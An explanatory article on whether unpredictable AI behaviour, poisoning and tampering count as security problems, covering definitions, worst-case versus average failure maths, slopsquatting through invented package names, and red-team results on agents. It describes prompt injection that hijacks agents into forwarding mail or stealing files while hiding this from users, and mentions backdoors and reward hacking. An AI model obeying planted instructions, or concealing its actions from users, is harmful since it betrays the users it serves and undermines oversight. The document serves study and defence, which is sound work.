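# Should unpredictable AI behaviour, tampering and poisoning be treated as security problems?

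## What do security, safety and reliability mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can fail on their own, as when a chatbot invents a court case or a car's vision software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. They can also fail because people manipulate them, by feeding them deceptive input, corrupting the data they learn from or altering the finished product. Computer security is the established discipline for dealing with manipulation. Specialists disagree about whether it should also cover failures that involve no manipulation, partly because engineers define "security" in at least two ways.

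Most of these systems are neural networks. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a neural network as a structured set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output, layer by layer. Developers start with arbitrary weights and gradually adjust them using training data. An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, often imperfectly, but nobody writes the rules of a trained model. Its developers therefore cannot reliably predict what it will do with a new input, even one very close to the training examples. Many models also give different answers when a user repeats the same question.

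### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should under the conditions it was built for. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as "continuity of correct service". The paper judges correctness by what the system is for rather than by its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. It acknowledges that people can therefore dispute whether a failure has occurred. This problem is much greater with a chatbot, because nobody can write down in advance the correct answer to every question a user might ask.

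Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause. A system can be safe without being reliable, like a car that will not start and so harms no one. It can also be reliable but unsafe, as a chatbot may be if it correctly answers every chemistry question, including those about nerve agents. Writers on AI disagree about what the term "safety" covers. Stamos (2026) uses "AI safety" in a set of Stanford course slides, *AI Safety Part I*, to mean every effort to stop AI from causing harm, including harm from deliberate misuse. Many others limit the term to unintended harm.

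### Two definitions of security

On the attacker-based definition, security is protection against people who intend to cause a failure or to gain something they are not entitled to. If no such person is involved, even a very bad outcome is not a security problem. Work that uses this definition starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. Rescorla lists many possible sources of attack on an AI system: the company that supplies the model, the websites that provide its training data, the customers, the documents users give it and the outside services it uses. He points out that misbehaviour by any one of them can make the whole system misbehave.

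Under the property-based definition, security means preserving a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, whatever threatens them.

Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can see it. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers recovered private training data from a model. Using a person's name and access to the model, they reconstructed the person's face well enough for online workers to pick them out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.

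Integrity means that nobody and nothing wrongly changes the information. The same paper cites an experiment on a medical dataset for predicting a patient's dose of warfarin, an anticoagulant. Researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8%, and the recommended dose changed by about 75% for half the patients.

Availability means that people entitled to use a system can do so when they need to. An autonomous car that exchanges messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment loses availability if someone floods the channel so that genuine messages can't get through.

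Each of these examples involves an attacker, but similar failures can happen without one. A software bug shows one patient's record to another patient. A clerk enters warfarin doses in the wrong units. A cooling system breaks down and the servers that handle the car's messages stop. All three are security failures under the property-based definition, but failures of reliability or safety under the attacker-based one.

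The property-based definition also leaves out some cases that an attacker-based one may include. Suppose a fraudster asks a writing model for a thousand persuasive scam letters and gets them. The model's data have not leaked, nobody has altered it and it is running normally, so all three of its properties are intact. Yet the fraudster is using it to gain something he is not entitled to, and many people who think in terms of attackers would want their security team to know about him.

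"Integrity" is also ambiguous, and much of the later argument depends on how it is read. Siva Kumar and colleagues define it as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the machine-learning system. But one attack they list under integrity is adding noise to an X-ray image so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal. That attacker modifies the image, not the system, so the label fits only if integrity covers the correctness of the output as well as the state of the system. On that broader reading, a wrong answer that nobody provoked also starts to look like a loss of integrity, and so like a security failure, and critics complain that this stretches the term too far. On the narrower reading, the property-based definition covers leaks, corrupted data and outages but leaves out a model that is merely mistaken.

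### A disagreement older than AI

The debate over what security covers is older than neural networks. Ross Anderson, the Cambridge computer scientist, described security engineering as building systems that stay dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance. Only malice involves an enemy, so the description gives some support to people who want security to cover accidents. But people who want to reserve the term for attacks can also cite Anderson, because he held that the usual skills of system engineering, such as testing and evaluation, deal only with error and mischance. He thought security engineers also need practice in thinking like an opponent, which they get by studying past attacks, much as chess players study past games.

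Avižienis and colleagues tried to settle the vocabulary by putting accidents and attacks into one scheme. They were writing for two research communities that had developed separately. Specialists in dependability, meaning the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, had realised that non-malicious faults were only part of the problem. Security specialists had concentrated on secrecy and had realised that integrity and availability needed more attention.

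The scheme describes a causal chain from fault to error to failure. A fault, such as a programmer's slip, produces an error when something activates it. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to failure. The system fails if the error reaches the service it delivers and makes that service incorrect. The scheme sorts faults by eight two-way criteria, including whether a fault arises during development or use, inside or outside the system, from nature or from people, and in hardware or in software. These criteria would allow 256 combinations, of which 31 are judged likely.

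Malice is one of the eight criteria. A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces to do harm by halting the service, reaching confidential information or improperly modifying the system. Faults without malice include mistakes, which people don't realise they are making, and bad decisions, which they make deliberately without foreseeing the consequences, such as leaving out a protection to save money. The classification also separates accidents from incompetence, because some very harmful errors come from people who lack the skill for the job, and calling those accidents would hide the cause.

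A single incident can involve both malicious and non-malicious faults. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to break a system's security, and in software it is typically a non-malicious programming flaw. An attacker's use of it is a second, malicious fault. Avižienis and colleagues define vulnerability more broadly than most security specialists do, as any internal fault that lets an external one do harm. They liken an intruder who exploits a flaw to a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding.

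Their definition of security itself lies between the two definitions, closer to the property-based one. They treat security as a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and compress it into "the absence of unauthorized access to, or handling of, system state". Because the definition says "unauthorized" rather than "malicious", an employee who opens a restricted file by accident has breached security. But a cosmic ray that alters a value in memory damages integrity in the broad sense they use for dependability, and it would be odd to call that change unauthorized.

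### The attacks in question

Poisoning means placing chosen material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, as in the warfarin experiment. It is one way to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a backdoor can look normal in tests that don't include the trigger. Tampering means changing a model's weights, its instructions or the software around it without authorisation. An uncompromised model is one that nobody has poisoned, tampered with or otherwise attacked.

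An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Rescorla explains how this works using an assistant that books meetings. Software called a wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools with descriptions. If the model replies with a request for a tool, such as one that checks two colleagues' calendars, the wrapper runs it and returns the result to the model, often without telling the user. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, by which time the meeting invitation has been sent. Some tools can run any command on the user's computer, so a mistaken or manipulated output may delete a file, whereas a chatbot without tools would only produce incorrect text.

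In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material a model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. For example, an email might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The owner asks only for a summary of the day's messages, but the assistant forwards the inbox to the stranger.

### How writers on AI divide the failures

In an early industry attempt to classify machine-learning failures, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard divided them by intent. In an intentional failure, an active adversary tries to subvert the system, infer private training data or steal the underlying algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system itself "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Their summary lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. The unintentional failures include reward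 hacking, where a system trained by rewards finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and incomplete testing under realistic conditions.

They assigned a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability only to the intentional failures. In practice, they combined the two definitions of security, using the three properties as categories and the presence of an adversary to decide what went into them. They also asked whether each attack breaks the traditional technical rules of access, and answered no for seven of the eleven. Someone who extracts private data by careful questioning, for example, sends queries just as a legitimate customer does, with no special privileges. This is awkward for a definition that depends on the word "unauthorized", because an operator can forbid a purpose in its terms of use while the machine accepts every step towards it.

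Microsoft later moved away from classifying failures by intent. Its team that tests AI systems by attacking them published a new classification for agents, summarised in Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). It defines security failures as those that result in a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society, as when a system gives some users worse service than others without being told to. The definition of a security failure depends on which property is lost, but the accompanying example still involves an attacker, who alters the system's objective. Microsoft has since added seven categories of failure in a second version, according to its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026).

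*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) of Ohio State University, gives the clearest recent statement of the attacker-based view. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks, which involve an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can use. Security includes preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability, but only "in the presence of adversarial actors". A medical model has a safety problem if it misreads an X-ray because the image is flawed, and a security problem if it does so because someone poisoned its training data to skew the diagnosis.

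They explain the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something went wrong. Eve may do identical damage to the message, but the checksum is no use against her because she can intercept the message, rewrite it and calculate a new checksum to match. Alice instead needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

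Lin and colleagues want to separate safety from security for practical reasons. Researchers could match their methods to the problem, using robustness tests for safety and adversarial modelling and cryptography for security. Funders could see which kind of risk their money addresses. Legislators could require testing before release for safety, and cybersecurity standards and incident response for security. They also expect clearer terms to help different professions work together and to strengthen public trust. They argue for these benefits from analogies and illustrative cases but do not identify a funder or regulator misled by the confusion, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

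They accept that an attack can cause an accident, as when someone hijacks a car and it crashes, and that an unintentional weakness can give an attacker an opening. They recommend managing safety and security risks within one framework.

Rescorla calls the distinction based on whether input is malicious "conventional (but not universal)" and finds its boundary blurry. He gives the difficult case of a user who means no harm but asks a chatbot for something without knowing that its designers have prohibited it. Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, so ordinary users learn to rephrase them, which may look much like probing for a weakness.

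### National security

"National security" is a third, political sense of the word, meaning the protection of a state and its people against grave threats. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Stamos read the change as a shift towards this framing. The engineering definitions do not determine which problems fall under it. Stealing one customer's address from a shop's chatbot is a security failure under either engineering definition, but it would rarely be a national security problem. An erratic model that nobody has compromised might become a national security problem if an army came to depend on it.

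## How does an accidental failure differ from one an attacker causes?

Accidental failures depend on which inputs a system happens to receive, whereas an attacker chooses the input. The risk of accidents therefore depends on the system's average performance across its usual inputs, while the risk from an attacker depends on the worst result that any input the attacker can supply would produce.

### An average and a maximum

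Suppose a system receives an input x, such as a photograph or a question. Let L(x) be the loss on that input: 1 if the system gets it wrong, 0 if it gets it right. Let p(x) be the probability that x is the next input to arrive in normal use. Then

accidental failure = Σ p(x) · L(x), over every possible input x

The sign Σ means "add up". Each error counts in proportion to how often its input occurs, so an error on a very rare input adds almost nothing to the total.

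Now let A be the set of inputs an attacker can get in front of the system. Then

attacker-caused failure = max L(x), over every input x in A

Here "max" means the largest value, and p(x) no longer appears. If A contains even one failing input, the result is 1, however rare that input is in normal use. The threat model determines which inputs belong in A. For example, a spammer can write any email he likes, but a banned customer walking past a face-recognition camera can change only his own appearance.

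The average is also much easier to measure. A tester counts the errors on a sample of ordinary inputs, and a larger sample gives a more precise answer. To find the maximum, the tester must search for a bad input, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that calculating exactly how well a neural network resists small changes to its input is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient general method. Researchers use approximate searches instead, which can make a system look stronger than it is.

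Many papers report a hybrid of the two quantities. Their authors take ordinary test images, look for the worst small change to each one, and give the share of images on which the model then fails:

failure under small changes = Σ p(x) · max L(x + δ), over every change δ no larger than ε

The change is δ, and ε is the limit on its size. This quantity averages the worst case near each image, so even measuring it perfectly would not guarantee anything about a particular image.

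### Three worked examples

Take a system that errs on 1 input in 10,000. A million ordinary requests produce about 100 errors, scattered among different users. Someone who has found one failing input can send it a million times and, if the system always responds to it in the same way, get a million errors. Finding one need not be hard. A person who submits ordinary inputs at random will need 10,000 tries on average, and 30,000 tries will succeed with a probability of 95%. At ten tries a second, that takes 50 minutes. (If the system's answers vary, simply repeating a request may pay off, and some errors, such as invented names of software packages, recur often enough to exploit. The next section deals with both.)

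Engineers often guard against accidents with redundancy. If three checkers each miss 1% of bad items and fail independently, the probability that all three miss the same item is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. That calculation doesn't hold against an attacker, who looks for inputs that all three miss. An attacker who has one gets past them every time. Even for accidents, the one-in-a-million figure is often optimistic, because checkers that learned from similar data tend to miss the same items.

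Attacks on one neural network often work on another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace this to the way networks store information. A network usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and a change aimed at one disturbs others. Networks trained on similar data tend to arrange their concepts in similar ways. In small artificial networks, where the researchers could control the arrangement, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more similar.

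Suppose an attack beats the first of three similar checkers and has a 98% chance of beating each of the others. If those two chances are independent, it gets past all three about 96% of the time. If the checkers are dissimilar and each chance is 5%, it gets past all three about once in 400 attempts. That is a large improvement, but it is still 2,500 times as often as once in a million. A patient attacker can also discard the failures and keep the attack that worked.

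If the checksum that Alice attached to her message to Bob is 32 bits long, it has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If noise scrambles the message at random, the damaged version will match the checksum about once in 4.3 billion cases. A message that Eve alters will match every time, because she recalculates the checksum.

If Alice instead uses a 32-bit keyed code, known as a message authentication code, Eve has to guess, and each guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of succeeding. The odds are the same as before, but they now hold even against someone trying to beat the code. A 32-bit code is still too short for many uses. If Bob's computer accepted a million guesses a second, Eve could expect to succeed in just over half an hour, so designers commonly use codes of 128 bits or more.

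### What follows for testing and defence

A system that scores well on tests can still be vulnerable to an attacker. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested networks that told apart pairs of categories, such as aeroplanes and cats, in a standard collection of tiny photographs. The typical network labelled 95.8% of unseen images correctly, but for about 90% of the images, the researchers could calculate a small change that produced a wrong answer. They then added random noise to each of these vulnerable images 2,000 times. Even when the noise was up to five times as large as the calculated change, only 2.6% of those images were ever mislabelled.

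They explain this with geometry. Treat an image as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each number that describes it. These photographs have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so n is 3,072. Let ε now be the distance from the image to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, and δ the maximum size of the random noise. If the boundary between the two answers is flat near the image, then

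chance that random noise changes the answer ≤ ½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

With noise up to five times as large as the smallest attack, the right-hand side is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. In so many dimensions, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary, but an attacker can choose one that leads straight to it. The real networks failed far more often than this formula allows, presumably because their boundaries curve and the search did not always find the smallest attack. Even so, 2,000 random tests per image missed nearly all the weaknesses.

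Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case in which the gap disappears because typical inputs lie almost on the boundary, so random noise easily causes errors. But nobody would want such a classifier, since the slightest disturbance changes its answer. A useful classifier keeps ordinary inputs some distance from the boundary, which protects it from everyday noise but also means that random testing doesn't reveal the errors an attacker could cause.

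Comparisons between models show a similar pattern. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports no consistent relationship, positive or negative, between how well models handle new ordinary data and how well they resist attack. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), scores averaged over many benchmarks correlated only weakly with accuracy under attack. Some individual benchmarks predicted it much better, so ordinary tests can be of some use, but a buyer could not reliably tell from overall scores which model better resists attack.

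Attackers also adapt to defences, whereas noise and wear do not. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if attackers must commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples of their work and train on them, but if the defender moves first, attackers can design their inputs around the finished model. By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Many had only made errors harder for the standard search methods to find, and a different search still found them. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes a German specification from 2020 that separates robustness to corrupted input from robustness to an active adversary in an "arms race" with the defender.

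Past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks for much the same reason. If a brake sensor has failed once in every 10,000 journeys, and the roads and the weather stay the same, an engineer can expect roughly that rate next year. The rate of attack depends on what people know and what they stand to gain. A weakness may go unused for years, then suffer thousands of attacks in the week after someone publishes it. (A model that searches for weak points itself, the subject of a later section, could also upset the average without any outsider.)

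It is difficult to decide how much a defence is worth without knowing how often attackers will appear. If a fraction q of inputs comes from attackers, the expected failure rate is (1 − q) times the ordinary error rate plus q times the error rate under attack. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended model made more errors than an undefended one on ordinary inputs but fewer under attack. The defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Developers can measure the ordinary error rate by testing, but they can't determine next year's q from a log of last year's traffic, especially if deploying the system gives people a new reason to attack it.

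### How realistic is the attacker?

The maximum depends on A, the set of inputs an attacker can reach, and Gilmer and colleagues mainly complain that researchers had studied an implausible A. They examined papers proposing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to make a model err. In well over fifty of these papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case where an attacker was restricted in this way.

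Researchers had worried that someone might subtly alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars would misread it. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works against any vision software. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Real attackers have other constraints. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match must get past copyright software while keeping the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping.

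Researchers tested how much a defence's success depends on which changes an attacker is allowed to make. They used what was then the strongest defence on a standard set of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that made small changes to every pixel. It failed every time when they changed only the background and left the digit legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six tries and requiring no knowledge of the model.

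They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Several of the defences they reviewed had lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which made this simple attack easier. When an attacker can choose any input, everyday errors are already weaknesses, and a defender who ignores them in order to block invisible changes loses more than they gain.

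Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this in a separate passage. He argues that the number of errors a model makes usually matters less for security than whether the errors are easy to find, recur reliably and work on many models. He points to a simple method that calculates which direction to shift each pixel to increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel that way by the same small amount. This produces only one of countless possible altered images, yet that image is very likely to cause an error on most undefended models.

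Goodfellow's point follows from the formula for the maximum, which does not include the number of failing inputs. The other authors' argument is stronger for attackers without expertise, who find errors by trying inputs, so every additional error helps them. A defender needs to know which kind of attacker to expect, and the whole group agreed that security research should start from realistic threats.

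### Does error in random noise predict error under attack?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) challenged the contrast between accident and attack more directly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argued that researchers working on random corruption and on adversarial examples were "attacking essentially the same problem in two different ways". Both groups study the same set of inputs, those that a classifier gets wrong. A random test measures how often noisy images land in that set, and an attack test measures how far an ordinary image is from the nearest point in it.

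For a classifier with a flat boundary, one of these quantities determines the other:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is the distance from a clean image to the nearest error, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the image, and μ is the share of noisy copies the classifier gets wrong. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1% it gives −2.33, so if σ is 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a 3,072-number image is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the clean image. If the classifier gets 1% of these copies wrong, there is an error more than twenty times closer to the clean image than a typical copy is.

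Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on several image classifiers, and most images came close to it. They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model gets a share μ of noisy images wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem covers only the surroundings of noisy images, so the link for clean images rests on the experiments.

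Training the models against attacks also reduced their errors on noisy images, and training them on noise moderately improved their resistance to attack. Several published defences that others had already broken did not reduce errors in noise, so an easy noise test could have revealed their weakness sooner. But models that resisted attacks better did not always handle corrupted images better. On images with severely altered contrast, a model trained against attacks was 55% accurate, compared with about 85% for an ordinary model, and fog caused similar trouble. On handwritten digits, one model became more resistant to small attacks but no better in noise.

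Accidental changes can also be far more damaging than random noise. One network was 57% accurate on a set of heavily noisy images, but only 10% accurate after the same images were saved as compressed files. People could hardly see the difference, and nobody had meant to fool the network. Average accuracy measured under one set of conditions may not hold after a routine change in how people store the data.

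Later in 2019, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that resistance to attack and resistance to common disturbances were independent. They considered blur, rotation and other changes as well as random noise. This may explain part of their disagreement with Ford and colleagues, who had found the link weakest for disturbances other than noise and blur. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard had already argued for a clear distinction between random and adversarial robustness in a theoretical paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015).

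Sutton and colleagues' results are compatible with Ford's. With Ford's distances of 0.23 and 5.54, Sutton's formula gives an error rate of at most about 3% under random noise, and the rate in Ford's example is 1%. Both describe the same geometry with different amounts of noise. Errors are common enough to count when the noise is more than twenty times as large as the attack, but may be too rare for any test to find when it is only five times as large, even though the attack is just as close. So errors under random noise are good evidence that an attack exists, but their absence is very weak evidence that none does. The two groups disagree about the remedy. Sutton and colleagues found that training on random noise did little to reduce vulnerability and greatly reduced accuracy.

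Stevinson and colleagues offer a reason why a model can behave well on ordinary data and still be open to attack. Ordinary inputs activate only a few of the network's overlapping concepts at once, so the interference between them stays manageable. An attacker can construct an input that activates concepts in combinations that never occur naturally. Stevinson and colleagues show that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the only cause.

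Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, for which the distance between two inputs is easy to calculate. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, since adding "not" to an instruction is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning. The difference between an average and a maximum also applies to language models, but Ford's formula does not directly convert a chatbot's everyday error rate into the distance to its nearest dangerous prompt.

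## Can an attacker exploit a model's ordinary mistakes?

An attacker can exploit a model's mistake if he can predict or provoke it and arrange to benefit when it happens. He doesn't have to poison the model or tamper with it. In the best-studied example, coding assistants sometimes recommend software that does not exist.

### Invented package names

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people have published in online registries. PyPI is the main registry for the programming language Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. A programmer downloads and installs a package by typing a short command with its name, and any code in the package can then run on the programmer's machine. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) points out that anyone with an email address can publish a package and that neither registry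 reviews a newcomer's first upload.

When a language model writes a program, it often names the packages the program needs, and it invents some of those names. If nobody has published a package under an invented name, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can ask the same model ordinary coding questions, note which packages don't exist and publish malicious ones under those names. A programmer who later gets one of the names from the model and trusts it will install the attacker's code. The attacker never has to contact the programmer, and needs no more access to the model than any customer has. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting", after "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled names to catch people who mistype.

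The model makes the same error before and after the attacker acts. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the invented package name is a non-malicious fault, and the attacker adds a malicious one that exploits it. Once the attacker publishes a package under that name, installation no longer fails, so the user loses that warning. A tool that checks whether each recommended package exists will catch an invented name that nobody has registered but approve the malicious package, much as Alice's checksum catches noise on the line but not Eve's forgery.

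In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models invent the names of software packages. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of those did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open-source ones. The models invented 205,474 different names.

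These percentages measure how often the models recommended imaginary packages, so they don't mean that a fifth of the programs would have tried to install one. Only about 7% of the output contained an installation command. The researchers obtained the other names by asking each model which packages its code, or the original task, required. This method is reasonable, because a programmer whose code fails for lack of a package might well ask the same thing.

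It matters more to an attacker whether a model repeats the same invented name. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. If every name had an even chance of recurring on each run, only about one in 1,000 would have reappeared all ten times. Evidently the model produces some invented names consistently and others only as one-off errors, so only the consistent ones are worth registering.

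People also mistype package names, and registries defend against the predictable errors. npm, for instance, rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones. That defence is weaker against names invented by a model, because only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one. An attacker can find the rest by questioning the model, but a registry can't recognise them by their spelling.

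Spracklen and colleagues also tested remedies on two open-source models. Further training on examples without invented names cut one model's rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of standard programming problems it solved on the first try fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Adding the names of relevant real packages to each question, which leaves the model itself unchanged, lowered that model's rate only to 12.2%. It lowered the other model's rate from 26.3% to 13.4%.

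### Newer models and real attacks

Churilov, an independent researcher, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist. This is about the same rate as the best commercial models two years earlier, and the one open model was no longer worse than the rest. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from the generated code and did not ask follow-up questions. The old prompts may also have been in the new models' training data, which would make the models look more reliable than they are.

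The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registers one of these could reach customers of several companies at once. Churilov estimates that his survey of nearly 200,000 responses cost about $1,160 in model providers' fees, and publishing packages is free.

Churilov had meant to keep the list of shared names private, but it was public by accident for about six months, which let him test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. In that time, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. One of the 24 packages contained malware, but he did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. The models also recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had previously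 found and removed malware.

The corrections to Churilov's work are a reason for some caution. Earlier versions reported higher rates and 127 shared names, partly because they counted correct code as wrong when a package's name differed from the name programmers use for it in code. In the latest version, Churilov checks every name against the live registries. The work has a single author and does not test agents that look up a package before recommending it, which might make far fewer of these errors.

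Several people have shown that package names invented by models attract downloads. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, an article in the Czech trade press, describes an experiment in which Bar Lanyado of the security firm Lasso published an empty package under a name that models kept inventing. The package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba copied the mistaken installation command into the documentation for one of its projects. Automated copying can inflate download counts, so the number of programmers deceived may have been lower.

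Aikido, another security company, tracked an invented package name that seems to combine the names of two real packages. It appeared in a set of instructions for coding agents, probably written by a model, and spread to 237 code repositories as people copied the file. A researcher registered the name before any attacker did, and the package continued to get a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions. In such a case, there may be no programmer who questions the name. In July, Kovacs (2026) reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers had used invented names to run code of their choosing through popular AI assistants.

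Those were all demonstrations or lucky finds. The best candidate for criminal use is PhantomRaven, a campaign of malicious packages that the firm Koi Security exposed in October 2025. According to Root.cz, Koi explicitly linked the packages' names to slopsquatting. But a name that looks like a model's invention does not prove that a model led any victim to the package, and the same doubt applies to the malware Churilov found. The method clearly works, but there is still little public evidence of criminals using it.

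### Randomness and repeated attempts

Slopsquatting depends on errors that recur, but attackers can also exploit occasional ones. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so an attack that fails may succeed if the attacker repeats it.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So

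chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt and the attacker tries it 300 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tried the same attack ten times would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it work, and might conclude that the system was safe.

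If each attempt has a small probability p of succeeding, an attacker needs roughly 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the developer reduces p from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts instead of 300. This reduction offers little protection if an attempt is an automated email, but a great deal if each failure costs money or alerts the defender.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. For example, in January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of hijacking, its term for prompt injection against agents. CAISI tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since superseded, with five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports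 that the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25.

With p at 57%, the formula gives a chance of failing 25 times in a row of less than one in a billion. The actual figure was 20%. A likely reason is that the tasks differed in difficulty. If one of five tasks never worked and each of the other four worked 71.25% of the time, the average success rate for a single attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, the four easier tasks would almost certainly have succeeded and the fifth still would not have, so the average would be 80%. These numbers are invented, and CAISI's tasks did not divide so neatly, but they show how repetition can stop helping.

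This is a general result. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of success on different tasks, and p̄ is their average, then

average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^N

The two sides are equal only if N is 1 or every task is equally easy. An attacker who keeps trying the same thing on the same target will therefore usually do worse than the simple formula predicts. An attacker who sends each attempt to a new, randomly chosen target matches the formula, because the attempts are independent and each has an average chance p̄ of succeeding. So the formula is more accurate for a fraudster willing to hijack anyone's assistant than for a spy who wants one particular inbox.

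Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts by learning from failure. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for the same model and tested them on tasks they had not used during development. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. A defender can learn too, and may block a sender after a dozen suspicious messages.

### The Gray Swan competition

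*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 13 models, most of them from 2025. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests to break AI systems, organised it with several AI developers, CAISI and the UK institute. The 464 participants planted text in emails, web pages and code that an agent would read. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user.

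Participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack the models, of which 8,648, or 3.2%, succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI stressed that every model was hijacked at least once but that the models differed sharply. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge poorly predicted which models would resist.

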